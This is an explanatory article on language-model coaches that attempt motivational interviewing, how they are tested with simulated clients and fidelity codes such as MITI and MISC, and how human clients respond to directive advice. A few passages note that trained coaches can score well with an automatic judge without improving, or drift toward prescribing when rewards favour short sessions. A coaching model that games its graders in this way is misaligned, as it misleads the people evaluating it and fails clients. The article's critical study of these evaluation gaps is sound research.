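# Language-model health coaches, motivational interviewing and compliant simulated clients

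## Motivational interviewing and the use of simulated clients

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling style that helps a person resolve mixed feelings about a change by voicing their own reasons for it. The psychologist William Miller first described it in a 1983 article on problem drinkers, and he and Stephen Rollnick developed it in a handbook now in its fourth edition. MI began with conversations about alcohol and other drugs, then spread to medical care, nutrition, social work, prisons and sport. In the fourth edition's opening chapter, *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, Miller and Rollnick (2023) count more than 2,000 controlled clinical trials involving MI.

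Developers have recently built automated health coaches that attempt MI using large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To test such a coach, researchers often have it talk to a second language model instructed to play a smoker or a drinker. This simulated client tends to agree with the coach, tell its story when asked and commit to a plan. MI is meant for people who do not readily do these things, so success with such a client may be weak evidence of the coach's skill.

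### Ambivalence and the four tasks

Ambivalence means wanting and not wanting a change at the same time. A smoker who says "I'd like to get up the stairs without stopping for breath" is using change talk, which is anything a client says in favour of changing. If the same smoker adds "but a cigarette is the only real break I get at work", that is sustain talk, the case for staying as they are. Miller and Rollnick (2013) observe in *Conversations about Change* that the two often appear in one sentence, joined by "but". They regard ambivalence as a normal step towards change and the most common place to get stuck. Most smokers already know what smoking does to them, so they rarely need a coach to explain it again.

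The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration's *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), a chapter of guidance for American clinicians, divides change talk into talk that prepares for change (desire, ability, reasons, need) and talk that sets it in motion (commitment, activation, steps already taken). "I want to quit" expresses desire, while "I threw the pack away last night" describes a step already taken. The chapter cites studies in which clients who voiced more sustain talk had worse substance-use outcomes, and clients who voiced more change talk and firmer commitment had better ones. These associations don't establish that the talk caused the outcomes, since someone already on the way to quitting would presumably also talk more about quitting.

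An MI session involves four tasks, which older texts call processes. Miller and Rollnick, in *Motivational Interviewing*, give each task a question as its chapter title:

- Engaging ("Can We Walk Together?") means listening well enough that the smoker trusts the coach and wants to go on talking.
- Focusing ("Where Are We Going?") settles what the conversation is about. A client may arrive with debts, a failing marriage and a cough, and the coach cannot draw out reasons for a change until the two of them have agreed which change they mean.
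- Evoking ("Why Would You Go There?") draws the client's own reasons for change out of them. The coach asks open questions and offers reflections, which are statements that hand back what the client said or make a guess at what they meant.
- Planning ("How Will You Get There?") turns those reasons into steps, starting from the client's ideas about what might work.

Planning comes after evoking because an ambivalent client has not yet decided whether to change. If a coach proposes a quit date to someone who half wants to keep smoking, the coach takes one side of the smoker's internal argument, and the smoker will probably take the other. Miller and Rollnick add that people trust their own opinions over other people's, and form those opinions partly by hearing themselves talk. On that view, a smoker who spends ten minutes explaining why now is a bad time to quit ends up more attached to smoking.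 The University at Buffalo's *MI Four Tasks* (2024) accordingly advises practitioners to hold off working on how to reach a goal until they understand why the person wants it, and to start planning only once the person shows signs of readiness.

A listener can hear those signs, which the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration says include more change talk, less sustain talk, questions about how people go about changing, and talk of what life would be like afterwards. A coach who hears them can ask a key question such as "What do you think you will do about your drinking?" If the client states an intention to change, planning can begin. If the client responds with sustain talk, the coach goes back to evoking.

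The order of the tasks therefore depends on the client's readiness rather than on how much time has passed. *Understanding Motivational Interviewing*, a summary from the international network of MI trainers, describes movement back and forth among the tasks and treats planning as optional. A client who arrives having decided to quit may need very little evoking. Early planning is hard to judge from the coach's words alone, because the same suggestion to set a quit date can be well timed for one smoker and premature for another.

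### The righting reflex

Miller and Rollnick use the term "righting reflex" for a helper's desire to fix what seems wrong with someone and promptly set them on a better course, mainly by telling them what to do. They trace it to good motives, since people who become helpers want to relieve suffering and to warn anyone they see heading the wrong way. Expertise strengthens the reflex because an adviser who knows the answer finds it hard to withhold. Many clients also encourage it by coming to a professional for answers.

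An ambivalent drinker who is told that they have a serious drinking problem and must stop is more likely to say "No I don't" than to thank the helper. Miller came to this view after noticing that the addiction treatment literature of the 1980s described clients as liars in denial, while the clients he had met on a ward where he mostly listened had been open and thoughtful about their drinking. He concluded that a good part of what clinicians called denial was a response to how they talked to clients. Experiments with human clients can test this idea.

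Miller and Rollnick also report a workshop exercise in which one person tells another why and how to make a change the other has been putting off. Perhaps one listener in 20 finds this helpful, "just enough to keep helpers doing it", and most feel angry, defensive or powerless. The figure is their impression as trainers, not a measured rate, but occasional thanks may explain why helpers keep giving this kind of advice.

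MI still allows advice and has a procedure for giving it. The coach asks what the client already knows and whether they would like to hear more, gives the information in small pieces, then asks what the client makes of it. MI rules out prescribing, which means advising, persuading or setting goals before the client has voiced reasons for change.

### How a test with a simulated client works

A test session starts from a client profile. In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built their profiles from conversations between real smokers and a chatbot. A language model read each transcript and filled in four fields: the smoker's background, motivations for change, barriers to change, and next steps they might consider. The researchers got 83 profiles from 106 transcripts.

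Usually, the whole profile then goes into a language model's prompt, its standing instructions, and the model answers as the smoker. A second model, instructed to practise MI, plays the coach, and the two take turns. *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) uses a third model, a moderator, to end the session when the coach stops persuading, when the client agrees to a plan, or after 100 turns. Under a rule like this, a client who agrees early produces a short session that looks like a success.

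A rater then scores the transcript. The rater may be a trained person using a fidelity code (a manual for scoring how closely a session follows MI), but is now often another language model applying the same manual. Zhu and colleagues had a model grade each session from 1 to 5 on empathy, partnership, cultivating change talk and softening sustain talk. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for the client, the coach and the grading, so any blind spot in that model could affect every part of the test.

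Recruiting people who are ambivalent about smoking takes time and money, and Zhu and colleagues point out that it also exposes them to a coach not yet shown to be competent. A simulated client costs little and comes to no harm. Researchers can also test every coach with the same simulated client profile, whereas earlier sessions would influence a human client. Yang and colleagues generated 258 sessions, three for each of 86 profiles, for every method of client simulation they compared.

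There has been comparatively little testing with people. In *New Doc on the Block*, Karve, Calpey and colleagues (2025) searched five databases for studies of AI systems that deliver MI and found 15 that qualified among 1,001 records. Four of the 15 systems used a large language model. Six studies checked fidelity to MI in a structured way, three were randomised trials, and three reported substantial changes in behaviour. The search ended in February 2025, so it misses the newest systems. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) similarly criticises research on health coaching in general for relying mainly on synthetic benchmarks.

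The same loop can supply training data. The simplest method is to train a coach to imitate the good transcripts. In reinforcement learning, the coach holds many sessions, each session receives a score called the reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. *TherapyGym (2026)* applies this to cognitive behavioural therapy, using a language-model therapist, simulated patients, and a reward based on model judges' ratings of therapeutic skill and safety. Human raters' skill scores for the trained therapist rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the safety violations they found fell from 0.38 to 0.20. Human ratings are an important check because a model can learn to score well with an automatic judge without improving in any other way, but they do not establish how the therapist would perform with human patients.

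Other projects vary the source of the reward. *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health (2025)* rewards the chatbot more when the simulated patient scores higher on a comprehension test after the conversation. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning? (2025)* involves no conversation. A language model predicts how a user in a given state would respond to a given action from a health-behaviour programme, and the training algorithm learns from these predictions which action to choose. The researchers then tested the result in a simulation built from real users' behaviour, a check that most purely synthetic set-ups lack.

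*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake (2026)* samples a group of interviews for each simulated patient and rewards the model according to how each interview compares with the others. It also deducts reward when an interview runs past 30 clinician turns. This limit is reasonable for an intake interview, but in MI it would penalize a coach who was still evoking the client's motivation after 30 turns and favor one who had rushed to a plan.

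These projects train therapists, patient educators and interviewers, but their methods would need little change to train MI coaches. *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days (2025)*, which built synthetic users with sleep problems and diabetes to test a health coach, states that its ultimate goal is to improve the coach. It leaves open how to simulate people who ignore the advice or who claim to have changed when they have not.

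### What a compliant client conceals

Several papers criticize simulated clients as too cooperative. *PatientAct (2026)* describes clients built by putting a full profile in the prompt as fluent but too ready to disclose, accept the therapist's reinterpretations and resolve their problems in a single session. *Beyond Compliance (2026)* finds existing simulators unusually open and receptive compared with real clients. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, saying that developers tune them to comply with users' requests and that they remain compliant even when they are supposed to play a reluctant client.

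In *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), counsellors and students rehearsed MI with simulated patients. They praised the patients' realism but said most were motivated and ready for change, and asked for more resistance and ambivalence. Participants' confidence in their MI skills rose over the sessions, though practising with easy patients might also raise confidence.

Testing a coach requires a simulated client whose answers depend on what the coach does. If one coach asks a smoker what worries them about their smoking and listens to the answer, while another opens by telling them to quit on Monday, an ambivalent person would probably reply quite differently to each. A compliant client, one that agrees, discloses or commits whatever the coach does, thanks both coaches and accepts a plan. Any score based on the client's side of the transcript, such as the amount of change talk or whether the client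 committed, is then about the same for both and doesn't distinguish the coach who evoked from the one who prescribed. A client that refuses everything would be just as uninformative. Reading the coach's side helps only to a limited extent, because a client who volunteers three good reasons in its opening reply has already met the condition for planning.

Three claims tend to run together in discussions of this problem, and each needs its own evidence.

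One claim is that language-model coaches prescribe by default. There is some reason to expect this, since developers tune these models to answer questions usefully, which puts them in much the same position as an expert who knows the answer. But this claim is about how coaches behave, and it could be true or false with any client.

Another claim, about measurement, is that compliant clients hide the prescribing. This could be false even if every coach prescribed, because a rater with a good fidelity code might catch the prescribing in the coach's words however warmly the client received them. The natural test is to run the same coaches with a compliant client and a more responsive one and see whether the coaches' ranking, or the gap between them, changes.

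The last claim is that training against compliant clients strengthens the tendency, so that a coach shifts from evoking towards prescribing as training goes on. A compliant client alone would not cause this shift, because a reward that is the same for evoking and prescribing favours neither. Something else has to favour prescribing, such as a bonus for reaching a commitment sooner or a penalty on long sessions. Only a comparison of the same coach before and after training can show that the shift occurred.

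## How fidelity codes tell evoking from prescribing

A compliant client does less harm to a test if a rater can recognise prescribing from the coach's words alone. Researchers commonly use two fidelity codes from the University of New Mexico. The older, the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), labels what both the coach and the client say. Miller, Moyers and colleagues (2008) date it to 1997 in *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)*. The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) is a shorter descendant that scores only the coach. A MITI coder goes through 20 minutes of a session once. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, a page from CASAA, the university's addiction research centre, states that a code this brief has to leave out client change talk.

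### Global scores and behaviour counts

*Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) has the coder write down the change goal before listening, because the coder can't judge whether a coach is drawing out reasons for change without knowing which change is meant. The coder then gives the segment four global scores from 1 to 5, starting each at 3 and moving it up or down based on an overall impression.

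- **Cultivating change talk** is the coach's effort to encourage the client's own case for changing. A coach who supplies the reasons, or who does nothing but educate, gets a 1. A 5 takes a marked and consistent effort to deepen what the client says in favour of change.
- **Softening sustain talk** is the coach's avoidance of the case against changing. Repeated questions about barriers lower this score even when the coach asks them skilfully.
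- **Partnership** is the degree to which the coach treats the client as the main expert on the change. A coach who prescribes the goals, lays out the plan or often shows the righting reflex gets a 1.
- **Empathy** is the coach's grasp of the client's point of view. Fact-finding questions alone earn a 1, and a 5 takes an understanding of things the client means but has not yet said. Warmth and sympathy don't count.

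The coder also tallies ten behaviours in each volley, a stretch of coach speech that lasts until the client says something more than "yeah" or "right". A volley can contain several behaviours, but each counts only once per volley, so four questions in a row count as one question and a list of twelve tips counts as one act of persuasion.

Three of the ten behaviours count as adherent to MI: affirming a client's specific strength or effort, seeking collaboration, and emphasising the client's autonomy. Persuading and confronting count as non-adherent. The other five are questions, simple reflections (which add little to what the client said), complex reflections (which add meaning), giving information, and persuading with permission.

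Small differences in wording separate the last two from persuading. In one of the manual's examples, a clinician who calls cardiac rehabilitation the best choice "for most people in your situation" is giving information, but one who calls it the best choice "for you" is persuading. If the clinician then asks what the client thinks of the option, the same opinion counts as persuading with permission, and coders separately credit the question as seeking collaboration. Confronting is harsher and covers open disagreement, shaming, warning and doubting the client's honesty, as when a clinician insists that a client is an alcoholic whatever the client thinks.

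A coach has permission to advise if the client asks for advice, the coach asks whether advice would be welcome, or the coach makes clear that the client is free to ignore the advice. This permission can last for several minutes. Coders put doubtful cases in the neutral categories. If they can't decide between persuading and giving information, they record giving information, and if they aren't sure that a remark is MI-adherent, they record something else.

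Moyers and colleagues combine the scores and counts as follows.

| Summary score | Formula | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | (cultivating change talk + softening sustain talk) / 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Relational | (partnership + empathy) / 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Percentage of complex reflections | complex / (simple + complex) | 40% | 50% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | all reflections / all questions | 1:1 | 2:1 |
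| Total MI-adherent | seeking collaboration + affirming + emphasising autonomy | none | none |
| Total MI non-adherent | confronting + persuading | none | none |

The thresholds are based on expert opinion, and the manual has no norms or validity data to support them. The non-adherent total is the closest measure to a count of prescribing, but it has no threshold because the developers had no data for setting one. A coach could persuade in every volley and still reach "good" on both reflection measures. None of the six formulas includes persuading with permission.

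### A coded example

In the invented exchange below, the client smokes and works nights. She tells the coach that cigarettes get her through a shift, but that she hates putting her daughter off whenever the girl asks her to quit. She says she coughs every morning now and doesn't want to end up like her father, who died of emphysema. She once stopped for six weeks and says she could probably do it again, though maybe not this year. The coach's first four volleys answer these remarks as she makes them, and the fifth comes after she expresses doubt about this year.

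| Volley | Coach's words | MITI codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cigarettes get you through the night, and it hurts to keep putting your daughter off." | Complex reflection |
| 2 | "That cough has begun to scare you. Where does your mind go when you hear it?" | Complex reflection; question |
| 3 | "You don't want your daughter to watch what you had to watch." | Complex reflection |
| 4 | "You stopped for six weeks. Doing that on night shifts took real stubbornness." | Simple reflection; affirming |
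| 5 | "Shall we set a quit date? Would the first of next month suit you?" | Question |
| 6 | "You'll need patches. You won't get through the first week without them." | Persuading |
| 7 | "Pharmacies sell them in several strengths. Start on the strongest, and tell everyone at work so they hold you to it." | Giving information; persuading |
| 8 | "Would it be all right if I shared some tips? Throw out your ashtrays, swap coffee for tea, walk at break time, chew gum, and ring a quitline when a craving starts." | Seeking collaboration; persuading with permission |

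Moyers and colleagues suggest using only the behaviour counts for clips of two to five minutes. Because this example also includes global scores, its eight volleys are best read as a condensed 20-minute segment. One reasonable coder might give the global scores below, and another could easily differ by a point.

| Score | Volleys 1–4 | Volleys 5–8 | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | 4 | 1 | 3 |
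| Softening sustain talk | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Partnership | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Empathy | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Technical | 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Relational | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Complex reflections | 3/4 = 75% | undefined (no reflections) | 3/4 = 75% |
| Reflections to questions | 4:1 | 0:1 | 4:2 = 2:1 |
| Total MI-adherent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total MI non-adherent | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The whole session rates "good" on both reflection measures and "fair" on both means. The second half alone doesn't reach "fair" on any of them. The percentage of complex reflections is the same for the whole session as for the first half, because a coach who stops reflecting adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator. The MI-adherent total is also the same in both halves, because asking permission to read out a list of tips counts as much as recognising what the client achieved on night shifts.

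The non-adherent total rises from 0 to 2. The coach gave eight separate pieces of advice in volleys 6 to 8, but the coder recorded only two acts of persuasion and one of persuasion with permission.

The global scores have a different weakness. Under the manual, a 3 can stand for mixed practice, so a coach who is lukewarm throughout and a coach who evokes well and then prescribes can get the same mark. A stricter coder might lower partnership for the whole session to 2, which would bring the relational mean down to 3, below the threshold for "fair". MITI can therefore expose this drift, but here that depends on a one-point difference in one coder's judgement. Scoring the two halves separately makes the drift obvious, but each global score then rests on less material, and Moyers and colleagues urge caution with shorter samples.

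### What the client's words add

MISC codes the client's utterances as well as the coach's. *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* (Ali, 2025), a University of Toronto thesis, uses version 2.5, with 19 codes for the coach and 17 for the client, two of which Ali added. The coach codes are finer than MITI's. They separate open from closed questions, for instance, and advice given with permission from advice given without it. The coder marks each client utterance as neutral or gives it a type, such as desire or commitment, and a direction, for or against change. The percentage of change talk is the share of client utterances that favour change.

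In the first half of the invented session, the client made five remarks for change and two against, which gives 71% change talk. If she is compliant, she might answer volleys 5 to 7 by accepting the date and promising to buy patches and tell her colleagues. Change talk is then 100% in the second half and 80% overall. If she is ambivalent, she might answer that the first falls in a bad week, that patches gave her nightmares and that she doesn't want people at work watching her. Change talk is then zero in the second half and 50% overall.

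The coach said the same words in both versions, so the MITI counts are identical. The MISC labels show the drift at once when the client is ambivalent, but make the prescribing half look better when the client is compliant. In *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, Houck, Moyers and colleagues also dropped the strength ratings that the previous version attached to client speech, so if a coder takes "I suppose so" as a commitment, it counts the same as a firm promise.

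Percentages for a whole session also omit the order of events. *Motivational Interviewing Sequential Code for Observing Process Exchanges (MI-SCOPE) Coder's Manual*, by Martin, Moyers and colleagues, presents a code designed to preserve this order so that researchers can study how each party's remarks follow the other's. With the ambivalent client above, a sequential coder would find sustain talk directly after both acts of persuasion.

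Lim, Jung and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating motivational interview quality using large language models and hidden Markov models*, used the order of utterances in another way. They took 40 sessions, 30 labelled good and 10 labelled poor, from AnnoMI, a public collection of transcribed MI demonstration videos. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each client utterance from −5 (away from change) to +5 (towards it), seeing only the conversation up to that point. In a hidden Markov model, such scores are signs of a state that nobody can observe directly. Here the client could be in one of three states, which were towards change, undecided and away from change. Fitting the model produces a three-by-three table of transition probabilities, which are the chances that a client in one state will be in each of the three at the next utterance.

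In the good sessions clients moved among the states, while in the poor ones they tended to reach "away from change" and stay there. To compare the two tables, Lim and colleagues squared the difference between each pair of matching entries, added the nine squares and took the square root, getting 1.54. When they reshuffled the good and poor labels 1,000 times, a gap that large almost never appeared (p < 0.001).

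Their attempt to predict quality is less convincing. Single sessions were too short to fit the model, so they predicted the quality of groups of seven sessions and reported 86% accuracy (the abstract gives 80%). Any two groups of seven drawn from ten poor sessions must share at least four of them, so the model had always been trained on most of the sessions in a poor group before being tested on it. When Lim and colleagues restored the original mix of three good groups to one poor one, the method identified only 40% of the poor groups. It also needs seven sessions for each prediction, so it can't locate drift within a single session.

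A hidden Markov model of this kind uses only the client's side of the conversation, so it would presumably group a coach who prescribed to a compliant client with the good coaches.

With human clients, changes in motivation during a conversation do seem to be related to later changes in confidence. Ali analysed conversations between smokers and two versions of an MI chatbot, and measured how steeply each smoker's motivation rose or fell. The slope correlated weakly with the change in the smoker's confidence about quitting a week later, at 0.28 for the first version (106 participants) and 0.20 for the second (93 participants, p = 0.051).

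### Where a coder can miss prescribing

In volley 5 of the example, the coach proposes a quit date to someone who has just said "maybe not this year". Coders have no code for a proposal that comes too soon, and because this one is a question, it counts as neutral. A coder who hears it as a sincere attempt to agree on a goal could even record it as seeking collaboration.

Polite wording can do the same for the rest of the second half. Suppose the coach had opened volleys 6 and 7 with "It's entirely up to you, but in my opinion". Moyers and colleagues code a sentence of this form as both emphasising autonomy and persuading with permission. With the same eight pieces of advice, the non-adherent total for the second half would fall from 2 to 0, and the adherent total would rise from 1 to 3, above that of the half in which the coach was evoking.

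Moyers and colleagues list cases in which the coder might lower the partnership score even though permission is technically present: the coach asks for it before nearly every comment, sounds insincere, doesn't wait for the answer, goes beyond what the client agreed to, or "dumps" too much information. Volley 8 fits at least one of these cases, since the tips start before the client can reply. So a coder can catch polite prescribing, but only through a global judgement. Because the developers worked mostly from audio recordings, that judgement depends partly on tone of voice, which a typed conversation with a language model doesn't have.

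A more basic problem is that the counts ignore timing. They are sums, so the eight volleys would give the same totals in any order, even if the coach opened with the tips and closed with the reflections. The wording of some global scores does refer to timing. A 4 for partnership describes a coach who doesn't insist on a resolution before the client is ready. A coach who gives the pros and cons equal attention after the client has begun to lean towards change may get only a 3 for cultivating change talk.

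Sampling adds to the difficulty. The manual recommends coding a random 20-minute segment. If a coach evokes for 50 minutes and prescribes for the last 10, three out of four segments contain no prescribing. A language model that grades the full transcript avoids this problem.

The opposite error is also possible, since the same date and tips might suit a client who arrived ready to quit. To tell the two cases apart, the coder needs to know what the client said before the advice began, and so must label the client's speech in order.

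The client's willingness also affects the global scores. Moyers and colleagues warn coders not to penalise a coach whose client offers no change talk despite the coach's efforts, but they have no matching rule against rewarding a coach whose client would have offered it to anyone. They openly accept this problem when scoring how well a coach softens sustain talk. If the client never argues against change, the coder can't know whether the coach's skill or the client's disposition was responsible, so the coach gets the benefit of the doubt and can score high. Moyers and colleagues expect this to produce "occasional dubiously high ratings".

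Such ratings would be routine with a compliant client. A coach who frequently misses chances to encourage change talk gets a 2 for cultivating it. If the client voices no sustain talk and the coder gives a 4 for softening, the technical mean is (2 + 4) / 2 = 3, which is "fair". A 3 for cultivating and a 5 for softening give a mean of 4, which is "good". MITI scores do shift when researchers keep the same coach and change only the client.

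The design of a test can make this worse. *CAMI* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) used measures from MITI and MISC to score several language-model coaches in sessions with simulated clients. It based all 38 client profiles on people whom a human counsellor had motivated in the original session. A moderator could also end a simulated session as soon as the client became motivated, which left the coach less time to drift.

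### How well language models apply the codes

Many evaluations don't use a fidelity code. Karve and colleagues credited 6 of 15 studies with a fidelity check, but by a generous criterion that accepted expert review or any predefined rating criteria as well as a validated code. Those six studies reported moderate to high alignment with MI. The review also included systems that generate only single remarks. Kumar and colleagues, for example, had experts judge the quality of the reflections in 150 generated responses. This kind of check can't detect drift because there is no session in which drift could occur.

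Trained coders are slow and expensive, and language models now often replace them. The models do well with broad categories but noticeably worse with fine ones. Ali built AutoMISC, a system in which one prompt splits each volley into utterances and another assigns the MISC codes. Four annotators trained with MI clinicians until they agreed well with one another, then settled on labels for 821 utterances from ten chatbot sessions with smokers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched these labels for 68% of coach utterances and 76% of client utterances.

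The macro F1 scores were lower, at 0.42 for the coach and 0.41 for the client. F1 combines how often the model is right when it assigns a code with how many of that code's true instances it finds. Macro F1 averages this over all the codes, so a rare code counts as much as a common one. Fair accuracy with a low macro F1 means the model handled the common codes well and many of the rare ones badly. When Ali merged the codes into six groups for the coach and three for the client, accuracy rose to 82% and 88%, and macro F1 to 0.80 and 0.87.

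AutoMISC at first had trouble separating advice given with permission from advice given without it, which matters for detecting prescribing. This was because the permission could be subtle and could come several volleys earlier. Ali then had the model reason step by step about permission. The 82% is encouraging because the six broad groups keep the two kinds of advice apart, but the test material contained very little unpermitted advice. AutoMISC classed 99% of the chatbot's utterances as adherent to MI. If the ten sessions were typical, only about six of their 580 coach utterances were non-adherent, which is too few to show much about how well a model detects prescribing.

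A summary score can also fail to distinguish between versions of a chatbot. Both versions of this one reached 99%, yet the smokers who used them rated the first as more empathic than the second.

AnnoMI is a harder test because it includes demonstrations of how not to do MI. On it, AutoMISC matched the experts' labels for 65% of coach volleys. For client talk, sorted into change, sustain and neutral, it matched them 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lim and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-4o (74%, kappa 0.53), but the much smaller Gemma 7B had a kappa of only 0.15.

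When ten MI experts labelled the same seven AnnoMI transcripts, their kappa was 0.47 for client talk and 0.74 for the coach's behaviour. The better models reach a kappa near 0.5 on client talk, so they agree with an expert about as well as experts agree with each other. The disagreements are mostly mild. In Ali's comparison, only 52 of 1,114 mismatches confused change talk with sustain talk, and the rest were about whether a remark was neutral.

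The highest agreement figures come from Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues (2026), in *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing*. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rate whole sessions on nine criteria adapted from MITI and MISC, and compared its ratings with those of 16 human raters on ten sessions. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 as the differences between raters become small compared with the differences between the things rated. It was 0.959 between the model and the average of the human ratings, and 0.866 among the human raters.

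The model's agreement with the raters' average doesn't make it better than a human rater. Averaging 16 people's ratings evens out individual differences, so anyone will agree with the average more closely than with a single rater. When Kamaleddin and colleagues compared each human rater with the average of the rest, a typical rater reached 0.944. Against single humans, the model ranged from 0.761 to 0.964. Thirteen of the 16 raters came from Prolific, which recruits members of the public for research, and only three were physicians with experience of MI.

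Kamaleddin and colleagues also ran their evaluator on 133 AnnoMI sessions, where it told good sessions from poor ones with 91.7% accuracy. Since 110 of the sessions were good, calling every session good would have been 83% accurate. Their precision and recall figures imply that the evaluator rated 5 of the 23 poor sessions as good.

In their simulated sessions, coaches prompted to act as novices averaged 1.18 out of 5, and coaches prompted to act as experts averaged 3.57. The novice prompt called for directive talk and premature advice in all ten exchanges. An evaluator that can tell these two kinds of coach apart might still give a middling score to a coach that evokes for five exchanges and prescribes for the other five.

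## How human and simulated clients respond to being told what to do

A rater can detect prescribing from the client's replies only if the client reacts to it roughly as a person would. Since the 1980s, psychologists have measured how people react to being told what to do, and their results give a standard for judging simulated clients.

### Experiments with human clients

Patterson and Forgatch first coded videotaped therapy sessions in *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance* (1985). Clients were more likely to resist right after the therapist taught or confronted them, and less likely to resist after the therapist supported them or helped the conversation along. This pattern alone doesn't show that teaching and confronting cause resistance, because therapists may do both most when a client is already being difficult.

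A second study therefore tested teaching and confronting with an ABAB design, in which the therapist withholds a behaviour for a while, introduces it, withholds it again and reintroduces it, all with the same client. If resistance rises each time the behaviour returns, neither the client's personality nor the passage of time explains it well. Patterson and Forgatch found that teaching and confronting did increase resistance. They tested one client at a time, which gives strong evidence that the effect exists but poor evidence of its size in people generally.

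Their subtitle calls this a paradox for the behaviour modifier, presumably because therapists who work by teaching provoke resistance by doing their job. *A functional analysis of resistance during parent training therapy* reviews later work on therapists who taught parents to manage their children. In the treatment of 70 children, parents resisted immediately after the therapist tried to intervene, and both the interventions and the resistance increased between the start and the middle of treatment. The parents' resistance also changed how the therapists behaved.

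The therapist's style clearly affected sessions with problem drinkers, but its effect on their drinking is less certain. Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, offered 42 people a two-session check-up. They randomly assigned each person to an immediate check-up in either a directive, confrontational style or a client-centred style, or to a waiting list. Audiotapes confirmed that the therapists behaved differently in the two styles. The confrontational style produced significantly more resistance, and resistance predicted worse outcomes a year later. Yet the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking, which fell by 57% within six weeks and stayed down for a year.

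The same trial found a correlation of 0.65 between how much the therapist confronted a client and how much that client was drinking a year later. This is weaker evidence than the result on resistance, because the trial randomized the style each drinker got but not how often the therapist confronted them within it. Heavier or more argumentative drinkers may have prompted more confrontation. The sample was also small. Even if all 42 drinkers contributed to the correlation, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.80.

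Change talk also depends on how the clinician conducts the session. Glynn and Moyers (2010), in *Chasing change talk*, had nine graduate students in clinical psychology talk with 47 undergraduates who had concerns about their drinking. The clinicians switched between two styles every 12 minutes. In one, they tried to evoke change talk and responded to it. In the other, they did a functional analysis, a neutral enquiry into when and why the student drank. The percentage of change talk was 1.19 standard deviations higher during evoking, a large effect by the usual conventions. The study compared evoking only with neutral questions, so it doesn't show whether prescribing would have reduced change talk. Students may also talk more about drinking less without changing how much they drink.

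### Correlations across 36 studies

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants, most of whom used alcohol or other drugs and had not sought treatment. The original research teams supplied raw correlations on request for 34 of the studies, which reduces the risk that disappointing results stayed unpublished.

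Their "MI-consistent" skills include open questions, reflections and affirmations. "MI-inconsistent" skills include confrontations, warnings and unsolicited advice, so they overlap heavily with prescribing. Most outcomes were risky behaviours such as drinking, so in the table a positive correlation with later risk behaviour means a worse result.

| Link | Pooled correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
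| MI-consistent skills and change talk | 0.55 | 0.49 to 0.60 |
| MI-consistent skills and sustain talk | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.48 |
| MI-inconsistent skills and change talk | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.13 |
| MI-inconsistent skills and sustain talk | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.24 |
| Share of skills that are MI-consistent and share of change talk | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| Change talk and later risk behaviour | about 0 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
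| Sustain talk and later risk behaviour | 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.24 |
| Share of change talk and later risk behaviour | −0.16 | −0.22 to −0.10 |

MI-inconsistent skills were correlated with more sustain talk, as MI predicts, but the correlation was weak (0.16), with under 3% of the variation shared between the two. Results also differed between studies, and two sites of one alcohol study found significant correlations in opposite directions (0.23 and −0.18). The therapists averaged above 4 out of 5 for empathy, and if they seldom told clients what to do, the studies provide little evidence of how clients respond to it.

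Sustain talk had a stronger link with good MI than with bad. Session length explains part of this. With the same mix of talk, a longer session contains more reflections, more change talk and more sustain talk, so these counts correlate. Magill and colleagues think there is also a real effect, because MI lets people examine both sides of their ambivalence. They point to studies that tracked the order of remarks, in which change talk was more likely than sustain talk to follow an MI-consistent remark. A client who argues for staying the same may therefore be responding to good coaching.

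Clients do not always push back after being told what to do. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* found that clients in treatment for substance use were no more likely than expected to argue against change right after an MI-inconsistent remark. They did so mainly when therapists asked about, or reflected, reasons for not changing. The study covers one unusual group of clients, but its finding supports MITI's rule that a coach who keeps asking about barriers should score lower on softening sustain talk.

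Sustain talk predicts worse outcomes, but the amount of change talk alone does not predict them. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* reports a similar pattern in counselling for harmful drinking in Goa, India, where less sustain talk mattered more than additional change talk. MI-inconsistent skills correlate weakly with sustain talk, which correlates weakly with later drinking. If this were a simple causal chain, multiplying the two correlations would give only about 0.03 between MI-inconsistent skills and later drinking. The evidence that telling clients what to do causes harm through sustain talk is weak, though it might cause harm in other ways, such as by driving clients out of treatment.

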